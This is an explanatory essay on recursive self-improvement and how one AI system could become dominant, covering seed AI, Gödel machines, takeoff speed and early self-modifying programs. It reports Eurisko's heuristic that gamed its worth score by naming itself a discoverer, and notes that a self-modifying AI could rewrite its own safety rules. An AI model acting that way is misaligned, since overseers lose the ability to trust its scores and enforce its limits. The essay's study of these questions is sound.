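# Bootstrapping and recursive self-improvement in AGI designs, and how quickly one system could become dominant

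## What bootstrapping means for an AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI improves itself, or its successor, in a way that also makes it better at making the next improvement. Several early plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, depended on it. Around 2000, a small group of designers who argued on a mailing list called SL4 hoped to build a modest system and let it do much of the remaining work on itself. If that could succeed, they had to decide whether to build one such system or several, and whether the number mattered.

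Mark Waser, a participant on the list, argued in May 2004 for having several AIs, which he saw as ordinary engineering redundancy. In his scenario, an AI with goals friendly to people adopts what looks like an improvement to those goals. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the new goals turn out to be catastrophic. Three other friendly AIs, in close contact with the first, have not made the change. They outvote the first AI, and it restores its old goals.

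Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that wanted to build a friendly AGI, disagreed. In *Re: One or more AIs??*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the sharp line between a group and an individual is peculiar to humans. People cannot merge, but AIs perhaps could, and a merged system can have redundancy inside itself. Suppose a messenger has three parts, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any failure stops the message. One messenger gets through 73% of the time. With two separate messengers, the chance that at least one arrives is 93%. If the two are merged so that every part has a spare, the chance is 97%. Yudkowsky thought a merged pair would probably beat even a dozen separate messengers. That can be true when each messenger has many parts that could fail, but in this example three separate messengers would already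 do better than the merged pair. The calculation also assumes that spare parts fail independently, whereas two copies of the same mistaken idea fail together. Waser replied that one AI with enough internal partitions ought to count as several.

Yudkowsky also made a moral argument that the hard part of the problem is the same for a thousand AIs as for one, because a thousand AIs that place no value on people could strike a fair bargain among themselves and leave people out of it. Earlier that year Ben Goertzel, another AGI designer, had suggested that an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being friendly might be much easier to build than one that is almost certain to be friendly. If so, it would make sense to scatter many of them far apart. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, replied that reaching even a 1% chance takes 99% of the work.

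None of this settles what happens if one system improves much faster than the others. Waser's vote works only while the four AIs stay roughly equal. Goertzel seems to have recognized how important this was. According to Bill Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, which records a related dispute with the Singularity Institute, Goertzel suggested that a key difference between the parties was how quickly they expected the singularity (the passage to machine intelligence far above the human level) to develop.

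### The compiler that compiles itself

Bootstrapping is a programming term for using a program to help build its own next version. In 1962, for example, Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language LISP in LISP itself. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. To get theirs started, they ran it inside an existing interpreter, a program that carries out LISP code directly, and had it compile its own source code. After that, the compiler no longer needed the interpreter. In AI, bootstrapping similarly means that a limited system uses its own abilities to build greater ones, with less and less outside help, though it still needs outside help to start.

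Some compilers also rewrite programs so that they run faster. Given its own source code, such a compiler produces a faster copy of itself, which seems to be the simplest form of self-improvement. The gains soon stop because the copy applies the same optimizations, all supplied by programmers, and running faster doesn't help it find new ones. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) illustrates this with hypothetical gains of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and none after a few more. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that this kind of optimization speeds a program up but doesn't improve how it is organized.

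*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the missing property with money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. His total earnings still rise in a straight line, very slightly steeper than before. The self-optimizing compiler is like this bond, because its gain is not reinvested to produce further gains. If the man instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 18 years.

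Yudkowsky's test for a real feedback loop is to give the process a sudden gain and see whether it then grows faster. In a thought experiment, he applied the test to the chip industry, where engineers use computers to design computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had machines from ten years in the future, the time needed to double computing power might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. A reader objected that nobody could design a modern chip on decade-old hardware, because the simulations need too much computing power. Yudkowsky thought a cluster of old machines would be enough, but he did not work at Intel and said he was guessing. The exchange shows how hard the test is to apply from outside, and people now want to apply it to AI companies whose engineers write code with AI.

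A self-improving system becomes recursive when each gain makes it better at achieving further gains, or "better at getting better", as Yampolskiy puts it. On his account, buying more memory does not qualify because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory would. Human culture falls just short of the definition. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky therefore called culture a weakly self-improving process and reserved "strongly" for a system that improves the part of itself that makes the improvements.

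Yampolskiy goes further and says that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, which builds a conclusion into the definition of "recursive". The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He argued that if "recursive" means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, then whether growth accelerates is an open question. For example, suppose that a system's first round of work on itself makes it 10% more capable. This helps with the next round, but the remaining improvements are so much harder to find that the next round yields only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The system fits Hanson's definition at every step, but ends up only about 21% more capable than when it started.

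### Good's argument

The claim that such a process would run away predates the AGI designers. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all, and that the statistician I. J. Good described a particular mechanism for this in 1959. Good's best-known statement of it, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), has four steps.

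1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

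Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In another passage collected by organism.earth, he predicted that someone would, more probably than not, build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, with one gap. Good compares the machine with any one person, but large teams design real machines over years, so a machine that outdoes each member of a team might still be slower than the team. Easily copying the machine would probably close that gap. The fourth step is in doubt because "better" could mean only a little better, after a long time, using more and more resources. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote the argument as an induction, which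 Yampolskiy summarizes: if one AI can build a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do the same, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. Chalmers said this works only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. The compiler doesn't meet this condition. Whether an AI researcher would meet it is an empirical question that can't be settled by Good's argument alone.

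Good's loop also begins only after a machine has surpassed every human. The AGI designers wanted to start much earlier, with what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, a system built from the outset to understand and modify itself. He thought they would still have to do the difficult work of giving the system some intelligence before it could improve itself, and he warned against counting on exponential growth from an unintelligent core.

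### Faster, more numerous or better

"More capable" can mean several things. An AI might run faster, do the same work with less computing power, or run as more copies. It might also think better, finding ideas that the earlier version would have missed however long it ran. Yudkowsky makes a similar division in a later paper on Good's thesis, when he asks what an AI gets back for reinvesting its mental labor: larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs.

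An AI's owner can fairly easily trade its speed for more copies, or the reverse. If a software change halves the cost of running the AI, the owner can run twice as many copies for the same money. In a blog post, Yampolskiy (2015) lists cheaper running, faster hardware and better software as ways AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, and adds that even a system that was expensive to develop would be cheap to copy. But extra copies are of limited use when one step has to wait for the result of another, such as a month-long experiment.

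Quality of thought cannot be traded for time or numbers in the same way. As Yudkowsky observed, a chimpanzee has about a quarter of the human cranial capacity, but it cannot do in four years what a person does in one. One person's advantage over six chimpanzees is also far greater than six people's advantage over one person. Speed and cost are easy to measure, but quality of thought is not. A company that reports large savings in running its models has shown the same kind of progress as the compiler. The savings may also fund research that leads to better models, but showing that requires separate evidence.

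### A copy, a design or a project

The question of how many AIs to build assumes that AIs can be counted, and for present-day systems there are at least three things to count. An instance is one running copy. A design is what the copies share, which is the numbers fixed in training and the code that runs them. A project is the company, laboratory or government that builds the designs and owns or rents the hardware. A company running ten thousand copies of one model counts as one project, one design and ten thousand instances.

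In 2002 Yudkowsky thought it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among more than one AI. Companies now do this all the time, but Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's agents are multiple instances running on the same training. This is a problem for Waser's plan, which needs systems that differ. Four copies of one design have a good chance of accepting the same bad idea for the same reason, in which case the vote would not protect against it.

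The same distinctions apply to the "self" in self-improvement, which Salvaggio asks about. When a copy of a present-day model writes training code, the company uses the code to train a successor, and the copy itself gets no smarter. The improvement loop therefore involves the whole project, including its people, chips and experiments. The generation time is how long one full round takes, from a system to its improved successor. Yampolskiy calls improvement by AI programs and human scientists together indirect recursive improvement, while in the direct kind the system makes all the changes itself.

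The dominant system could be an instance, a design or a project. A single instance that pulls ahead of its siblings is unlikely to stay ahead for long if its owner can copy the improvement to all of them. One design could do most of the world's mental work without anyone being in charge of the whole, if its copies served thousands of customers with opposed purposes. One project could control the best designs and most of the hardware, with people still directing it. The designers of the early 2000s mostly pictured all three coinciding in a single AI that is its own design and soon needs no project behind it.

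The boundaries between AIs are also not always sharp. Kaj Sotala (xuenay, 2016) considers many AIs that share information so fully that several of them process the same data at once. He thinks the difference between such a group and one AI with many parts may be only a matter of degree. He expects such close cooperation mainly where one actor has made all the AIs. That gives some reason to count projects before individual AIs when assessing power.

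### From self-improvement to dominance

The argument that the number of systems matters depends on a series of claims, each of which could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. **The system can improve itself.** It finds changes that its builders had not found, and needs less of their help as it goes on.
2. **The gains compound.** Each one raises the ability to make more, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of what remains.
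3. **They compound faster than rivals can catch up.** Copying, theft, or the rivals' own self-improvement do not close the gap in time.
4. **The lead turns into power.** Being ahead in intelligence brings control over money, weapons, factories or governments.
5. **Therefore the number built matters, and so does which comes first.**

Evidence for one claim gives little support to the next. For example, a program that rewrites its own code in a laboratory is evidence that systems can improve themselves, but it doesn't show whether such a system would get ahead of its rivals.

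The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Whether rivals can catch up depends largely on how long the takeoff is compared with the leader's head start. If one project is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts ten years, its rivals go through nearly all of it at the same time as the leader. If the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before any rival begins.

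A head start might also matter if there is a threshold. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, compares two nuclear chain reactions in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* Each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new neutrons in one reaction and 1.02 in the other. After a hundred rounds, a thousand neutrons have dwindled to about 130 in the first and grown to about 7,200 in the second. Two AI projects could be this close and still have very different futures, which is a good reason not to infer safety from a narrow gap. It is a weaker reason to expect one winner, since a project at 0.98 this month may reach 1.02 the next. The site's own example from the industry supports both views, since OpenAI produced a useful chatbot before everyone else, but a number of competitors then caught up.

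For the step from a lead to power, the usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI, but a world government of human beings would also qualify, and the holder of a decisive advantage might decline to use it and so never create a singleton. (In the 2004 exchange with Waser, Yudkowsky used "singleton" for a single mind, which is a different thing.)

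If the chain holds, Waser's three extra AIs offer little protection unless they improve at the same pace as the first, because an AI that pulls ahead no longer has to accept the vote. If the chain breaks before the end, several systems could keep checking one another. They would still need to differ enough to notice each other's mistakes, and at least some would need to care what happens to people.

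## How early AGI designs were meant to improve themselves

The designers of the early 2000s had almost no working systems to point to, so their arguments that an AI could improve itself and that its gains would compound were theoretical. At best, such a design shows that a self-improving system is a coherent idea and specifies the conditions the system would have to meet. The designs differ in what the system starts with, what it may change and how one gain would lead to the next, but they differ most in how the system judges a change. Yudkowsky expected an AI to judge changes using its general intelligence, much as an engineer does. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a mathematical proof before every change.

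### Seed AI

The term "seed AI" goes back at least to September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a long, half-finished design document with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". He developed the theory in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and presented it again in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The 2001 account served as background for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

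A seed AI starts as a complete but crude mind that programmers build by hand on five levels. The lowest level is ordinary code. The second is sensory modalities, each of which handles one kind of input, as human vision does. The next three are, in order, concepts, thoughts that combine concepts, and deliberation, which strings thoughts together to reach a goal. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) suggested that programmers might write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then later delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the idea is useful, to see whether it forms the symbol again. He guessed that an AI with fairly simple symbols and short sequences of thought could learn tic-tac-toe.

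Yudkowsky wanted all five levels because he thought earlier researchers had failed by looking for a single key to intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing. In his view, intelligence comes from many parts that depend on one another. To redesign itself, an AI must understand what each part does for the whole. A young seed AI would understand little, so it could work only on small components, and the programmers would have to supply a clear measure of success for each one. As the AI came to understand more of its design, it could change larger parts and judge the results itself.

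The gains would compound because the AI programs with the same intelligence that it is improving. Suppose it finds a better way to form concepts. It is now a slightly better programmer, and may see a further improvement to concept formation or to another part that it has already rewritten. While it has rewritten only a few small parts, these secondary gains are weak. Yudkowsky described four periods of development:

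1. The AI is no more help than an optimizing compiler.
2. It improves a handful of components, but not by enough to speed up the project noticeably.
3. It does a significant share of the work, while nearly all the creative steps still come from people.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it.

He stopped there, before the AI caught up, and remarked that AI researchers generally treated what came next as taboo.

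Yudkowsky argued that such a system could overtake its programmers because an AI has several advantages over people when it works on minds. People cannot observe or edit their own neurons, but an AI could inspect its own memory, attention and code. It could also have a sensory modality for code, which human programmers lack. He compared them to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out the picture one dot at a time. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a chip performs billions of sequential steps a second, so simple thinking could run much faster. An AI can also add hardware. He estimated that human evolution took five million years to enlarge the prefrontal part of the brain sixfold relative to other primates, and that computing power would grow as much in 3.9 years at the chip industry's pace.

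These arguments seem sound for the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind, which programmers had written and could read. They apply only partly to present-day language models, because training sets the billions of numbers in a model, and nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads source code. A model can still be very good at writing the code that trains its successor, but this is more like the work of a human AI researcher than the direct self-inspection Yudkowsky described.

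Yudkowsky (1998) first worked out the idea of a threshold in *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead at once to superintelligence. The paper describes self-improvement in terms of power (the raw computing available), efficiency (how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power) and intelligence, which lets the AI improve its own efficiency. The process stalls if the extra efficiency produces only a small further gain in intelligence, but sustains itself if the gain is at least as large as the one before. Yudkowsky called the point where it becomes self-sustaining the "Transcend Point", and expected the AI to reach it when it understood its own architecture. Until then, the AI could only tune what it already had, a limit he thought had also stopped Eurisko, an earlier program that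 revised its own rules. He guessed that a seed AI would get stuck somewhere below human level, then shoot past it.

Yudkowsky also found an argument for More's side. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which could mean that minds in general tend to get stuck at that level. He answered that genes and cell growth wire the human brain, not human intelligence, so we can learn little from the human record about a mind that redesigns itself. He granted that a seed AI with just the wrong amount of computing power might stay at human level for years, and put the upper limit at about ten years.

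In 2002 he added that it would be too great a coincidence for AI progress to stop exactly at the level of the first species able to study the question. This is a good argument against a permanent stop, but it gives much less support to the idea that AI would pass the human level quickly, since slow, steady improvement would also take it past that level. Progress may also slow near the human level without any coincidence, because an AI beyond it would no longer have human examples and teachers to learn from.

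Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002 that nobody had any idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay, or how fast progress would be after it. His early writing assumed a quick takeoff partly as a safety precaution. In *Milestones for GISAI*, he defined a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. He advised planning the engineering on the assumption that humanlike intelligence would come late and only after a great deal of work, but planning safety on the assumption that a hard takeoff might begin much earlier, even during the first stage of development, when the system was still modifying itself unintelligently.

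### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed an AI that relies on proof instead of its own judgment when deciding whether to rewrite itself. The machine starts with two programs. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, however poor. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's software would be worthwhile. A rewrite may change any part of that software, including the solver, the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even change the machine's goal, if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one.

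To prove anything about itself, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, usually the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time t and the end of its life T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step and E is the expected value. The machine may carry out a rewrite only when it has proved what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

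u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the old code and go on searching)

Suppose the machine has to finish a long calculation and gets a larger reward the sooner it finishes. With its present code, the solver needs another 800,000 seconds and spends nearly all of them in one subroutine. A rewrite could go as follows.

1. The proof searcher produces a candidate that replaces the subroutine with a faster one.
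2. From the axioms about its hardware and code, it proves that the new subroutine always gives the same output as the old one in half the number of steps.
3. It deduces that the calculation would finish in about 400,000 seconds, plus ten seconds to install the change, and that this would earn more reward.
4. It compares this with waiting. The new code still contains the proof searcher, so the machine could still find any later improvement, about ten seconds behind schedule. The proof has to show that this delay costs less than the faster subroutine gains.
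5. The theorem names the moment at which the switch is worthwhile. The machine checks that it still has time, waits for the moment and hands control to the new code.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the old searcher might have been about to find something far better. But the machine only has to prove whether switching or continuing the search has the higher expected reward, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber thinks this may be easy when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install.

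The design's main theorem follows from the comparison with waiting. Continuing to search covers every rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, but it holds only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and proof searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will reach the best possible program, or that it will ever find a rewrite at all.

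If a Gödel machine improved its proof searcher, its gains would compound because it would find the next rewrite sooner. But this depends on its goal. Schmidhuber points out that in some environments the most rewarding thing to do is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete its proof searcher and remain unintelligent, which would still be an improvement by the design's standard.

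Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those may concern good rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because he thinks people do not do much better when a rewrite has no proof. That seems wrong about engineering, where people constantly adopt changes that did well in tests but that they cannot prove are improvements. A machine that required proof would have to reject most of these changes.

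Other proofs exist but take too long to find. The searcher tries short proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running the right program directly, but the factor can be enormous. Suppose the right program has 30 instructions, with ten possibilities for each, and runs for a thousand steps. The searcher gives this program about one part in 10^30 of its time, so finding the proof may take around 10^33 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take about 30 million years. The machine could shorten this by first finding a provable improvement to the searcher, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find that improvement.

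### Trusting a successor's proofs

The hardest theoretical problem arises when the new code will also rewrite itself. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a formal system can prove "if statement S is provable in this system, then S is true", then it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

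A machine may have to evaluate a successor that has the same axioms and will rewrite itself whenever it finds a proof that a rewrite is good. The machine could try to justify approving this successor by reasoning that each future rewrite will have a proof behind it and will therefore be good, but Löb's theorem blocks the last step. The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

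Schmidhuber argues that his design needs no separate treatment of later rewrites because the target theorem already takes them into account. The theorem does, but the machine may not be able to prove the theorem. Even the simple rewrite above ran into this problem at the fourth step, which counted the ability to make later improvements as a benefit and so assumed that the proofs behind them can be trusted.

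Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that probabilistic forms of self-trust partly avoid the obstacle. These provide only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited number of steps. People cannot prove their own reasoning sound either, yet they have improved their tools for thousands of years. The obstacle therefore threatens the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive much more than it threatens self-improvement in general. Losing that guarantee is still serious for anyone who hoped to prove that an AI would stay friendly through thousands of rewrites.

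### Designs that learn in stages

Goertzel's designs lacked this guarantee. He worked on Novamente in the early 2000s and later on OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of it. Both systems start with a network of weighted links between pieces of knowledge and several learning methods that all work on this network. For example, one method reasons with probabilities, and another breeds small programs by selecting the ones that perform well. Goertzel wanted teachers to raise the system in a virtual world, where it would control a simulated body and progress through stages based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of childhood. In the earlier stages, it would change its knowledge and skills and judge them by whether they helped it reach its goals. It would make deep changes to its own ways of reasoning only in the last, reflexive stage.

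Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, included "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" in what they meant by AGI, so they saw the ability to work on oneself as part of general intelligence from the start. The plan is to teach a system to reason about the world first, and the gains compound if it can then apply the same skill to itself. The teaching takes time, at least at first, which gives people a chance to watch what the system is becoming. But the plan leaves open what happens after the system starts working on itself, which is also when a seed AI's rapid growth would begin.

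Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel and their colleagues built limits on self-improvement into AERA, a system they described in 2013. AERA starts from a small hand-written seed that contains a few goals and some basic knowledge of how to act. It then builds many small models, each of which predicts that one thing will follow another in certain conditions. It keeps the models whose predictions come true and discards the ones that fail. Some of the models describe AERA's own operation, which helps it decide which lines of reasoning to pursue in its limited time. The self-improvement is recursive because better models of itself should make its later learning more efficient. The designers call it "bounded" because the system stays within constraints that they set and always works with limited time and knowledge.

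A prototype of AERA learned to take part in a spoken interview by watching people do it. This is stronger evidence than a design alone because it shows that a small seed can grow into a system with a complicated skill. It doesn't show that AERA kept improving its ability to improve itself, or that the approach would work for designing AI systems. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless name bounded self-improvement as one of the frameworks that safety research should build on.

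### What might slow an explosion

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion would probably lead to systems with 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence. Their only prerequisite was an AGI that understands its own design as well as its human designers do. The explosion would begin when such an AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". To examine what could get in the way, they used a list of possible limits from the futurist Anders Sandberg and added an objection about quantum computing.

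| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working AGI would attract huge sums from companies and rival governments, whatever the state of the economy. |
| Slow experiments | Laboratories lack scientists more than they lack time, and extra scientists would find faster ways to experiment. |
| Software complexity | The AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
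| Scarce hardware | An AGI that needed a supercomputer would spread slowly at first, then help to make hardware cheaper. |
| Bandwidth | Many research problems split into separate parts, and signals in the brain are so slow that there is plenty of room for improvement. |
| Delays from the speed of light | Electronic signals could give a thousandfold speedup over neurons before these delays mattered much. |
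| A need for quantum computing | There is no evidence for it in the brain, and it would only cause a delay. |

The replies about bandwidth and the speed of light are convincing for the first few factors of ten. The reply about experiments is weaker. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run into a shortage of scientists and a limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. That may be true today, but a large increase in the supply of scientists would soon make experiments the main constraint. Suppose that a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the project would still take three months, a quarter of the original time, unless they also found quicker experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel expect they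 would, but admit that nobody can know in advance how much quicker experiments can become.

The reply about software has a similar problem because it relies on faster hardware, and developing new chips requires slow physical experiments. If software and experiments are both difficult, neither reply can be used to defend the other.

Their definition of an explosion is also looser than the name suggests, since it includes a climb to 1,000 times human intelligence that takes a century. An explosion that slow could leave rivals plenty of time to catch up. They also doubted that a lone inventor or a secretive team could get far ahead of everyone else. They made a reasonable case that improvement would continue well past the human level, but gave much less reason to expect that one system would leave the others behind.

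### Limits from the theory of computation

Sandberg's list mostly covers practical obstacles. Yampolskiy also surveys the limits that computation itself places on self-improving software. He distinguishes three levels, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with examples. At the lowest, a program changes its code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the second, a program improves its performance within a fixed method and eventually runs into diminishing returns. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, which Zhang and colleagues conclude no deployed system has convincingly reached.

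One limit on self-improvement is that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether a change would improve it. But a self-improving system doesn't have to judge every possible change, and it can test many of them by running them for a limited time. A change can still look good throughout the test and fail afterwards.

Another limit applies to a program that rewrites itself with no information from outside. Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2010 that if the process involves no randomness, the original program and the number n completely determine the result after n rewrites. The amount of information in the program can therefore grow only as fast as the number of digits in n. A million rewrites add about 20 bits, less than the information in three typed letters. But a program can become much more capable without gaining much information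 in this sense. One that starts with only the rules of chess can become very strong by playing against itself, because it uses computing time to work out what the rules imply. Mahoney's limit is a good reason to think that a system sealed off from the world could never discover facts about it, but the limit doesn't apply to a system that runs experiments.

### What a language model would have to know about itself

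Zhang and colleagues update the theory by asking what it would take for a language model's improvements to compound. They start from a problem the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over many generations, more complex. Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complexity above which machines can build others at least as complex as themselves, and below which each machine builds a simpler one.

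His design for a machine above that level has a constructor that can build anything from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller that runs the two in the right order. The machine also carries a blueprint of all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate this blueprint, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The new machine can then do the same. If a chance change to the blueprint is harmless or useful, later generations inherit it.

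Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program contains a description of itself, and repeats a cycle:

1. It simulates its own operation for at most T steps.
2. It evaluates the result.
3. It modifies its own source code in light of the evaluation.
4. It runs the modified program, which starts the cycle again.

Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that there are programs with access to their own code. From this, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. They also prove a converse, that a self-contained program able to make any change to itself in a directed way must include a full description of itself and the means to read it. They conjecture that a system needs this kind of "introspection" to keep modifying itself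 recursively without outside help.

Zhang and colleagues find that present-day language models can judge to some extent which questions they can answer, but predict their own behavior poorly and often fail to detect their own mistakes. When models revise their answers without outside feedback, the answers typically stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse. As far as Zhang and colleagues can tell, deployed models also lack access to the numbers that determine their behavior, and there are far too many of these numbers to fit into the text that a model can process at once. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code around a language model and keep versions that do well in tests, but they leave the model itself unchanged and depend on tests that people have designed.

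The theorems are about which changes are possible, and "any other program" includes all the worse ones. In one step of the argument for the claim about reach, the program goes through every possible content for the changeable part of its code and accepts each in turn. This eventually produces a brilliant program in the same way that typing every possible sequence of letters eventually produces a good novel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee steady gains in performance.

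The converse is also less of a barrier than it seems, because it applies to a system that contains everything it needs. A company improving a model has complete copies of its parameters, training code and training records, and can test a change by training a new model. Neither the company's staff nor the model has to hold a full description of the model in mind. Human researchers made language models much better over many years without a detailed understanding of their own brains. The threshold is therefore most relevant to an AI working alone, which is what the designers of the early 2000s expected. If such an AI can change all of its own code, it can change any safety rule written there, so Zhang and colleagues want people to enforce the rules from outside the system.

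### Why the designs do not give a speed

The designs give good reason to think that self-improvement is a coherent idea, and their accounts of what it requires are fairly consistent. The system needs a way to represent what it is changing, a test that distinguishes good changes from bad ones, and gains that improve its ability to find more. These conditions don't determine how large the gains are or how long each round takes.

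Loosemore and Goertzel's article shows how much depends on those numbers. They imagine that the first AGI might take two months to double its intelligence if it ran on ordinary hardware, or five years if it needed an expensive supercomputer and its owners moved slowly. Going from human level to 1,000 times human level takes about ten doublings. If the doubling time stayed constant, the same design could take 20 months in the first case and 50 years in the second.

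Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the central issue as the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much a system improves when it applies its intelligence to improving itself. A design can explain why there should be some return, but estimating its size requires a working system to measure, or at least a record of what past research effort has produced.

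## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

By the end of the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had a working program, Eurisko, that revised its own rules. Since 2023, several groups have built programs that use language models to revise their own code. A program can get much better at its task without getting any better at improving itself, so it is easy to read too much into these results.

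Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give criteria for telling the two apart. They call the part of a system that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes the improver. In a system built on a language model, the changes may go to the model's parameters or to its harness (the prompts, tools and memory around the model, and the code that controls them). Either kind of change can leave the improver as it was. To show that the improver itself has become better, researchers have to start the old and new improvers from the same system, give them equal resources, and check independently which one produces the larger gains, which few experiments have done.

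### Eurisko

Lenat's earlier program AM explored mathematics in the mid-1970s using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat concluded that heuristics suited to set theory, where AM started, worked poorly on the concepts it had reached. AM needed new heuristics, and he thought a program could search for them the same way it searched for mathematical concepts. Eurisko therefore stored each heuristic as a record with named fields, such as when to apply it and how useful it had been. Heuristics could edit these records, including their own.

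The best-known test of Eurisko was a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles between possible fleets and turned the results into design rules. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armored. He won again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules.

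Lenat's involvement weakens these victories as evidence of self-improvement. He went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He thought neither could have won alone, though no score exists for Eurisko working without him.

Eurisko gave each heuristic a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could edit any code added to prevent this, so Lenat put a small part of the program out of their reach. All the later systems described here also have a part that the program is not supposed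 to change, usually the test.

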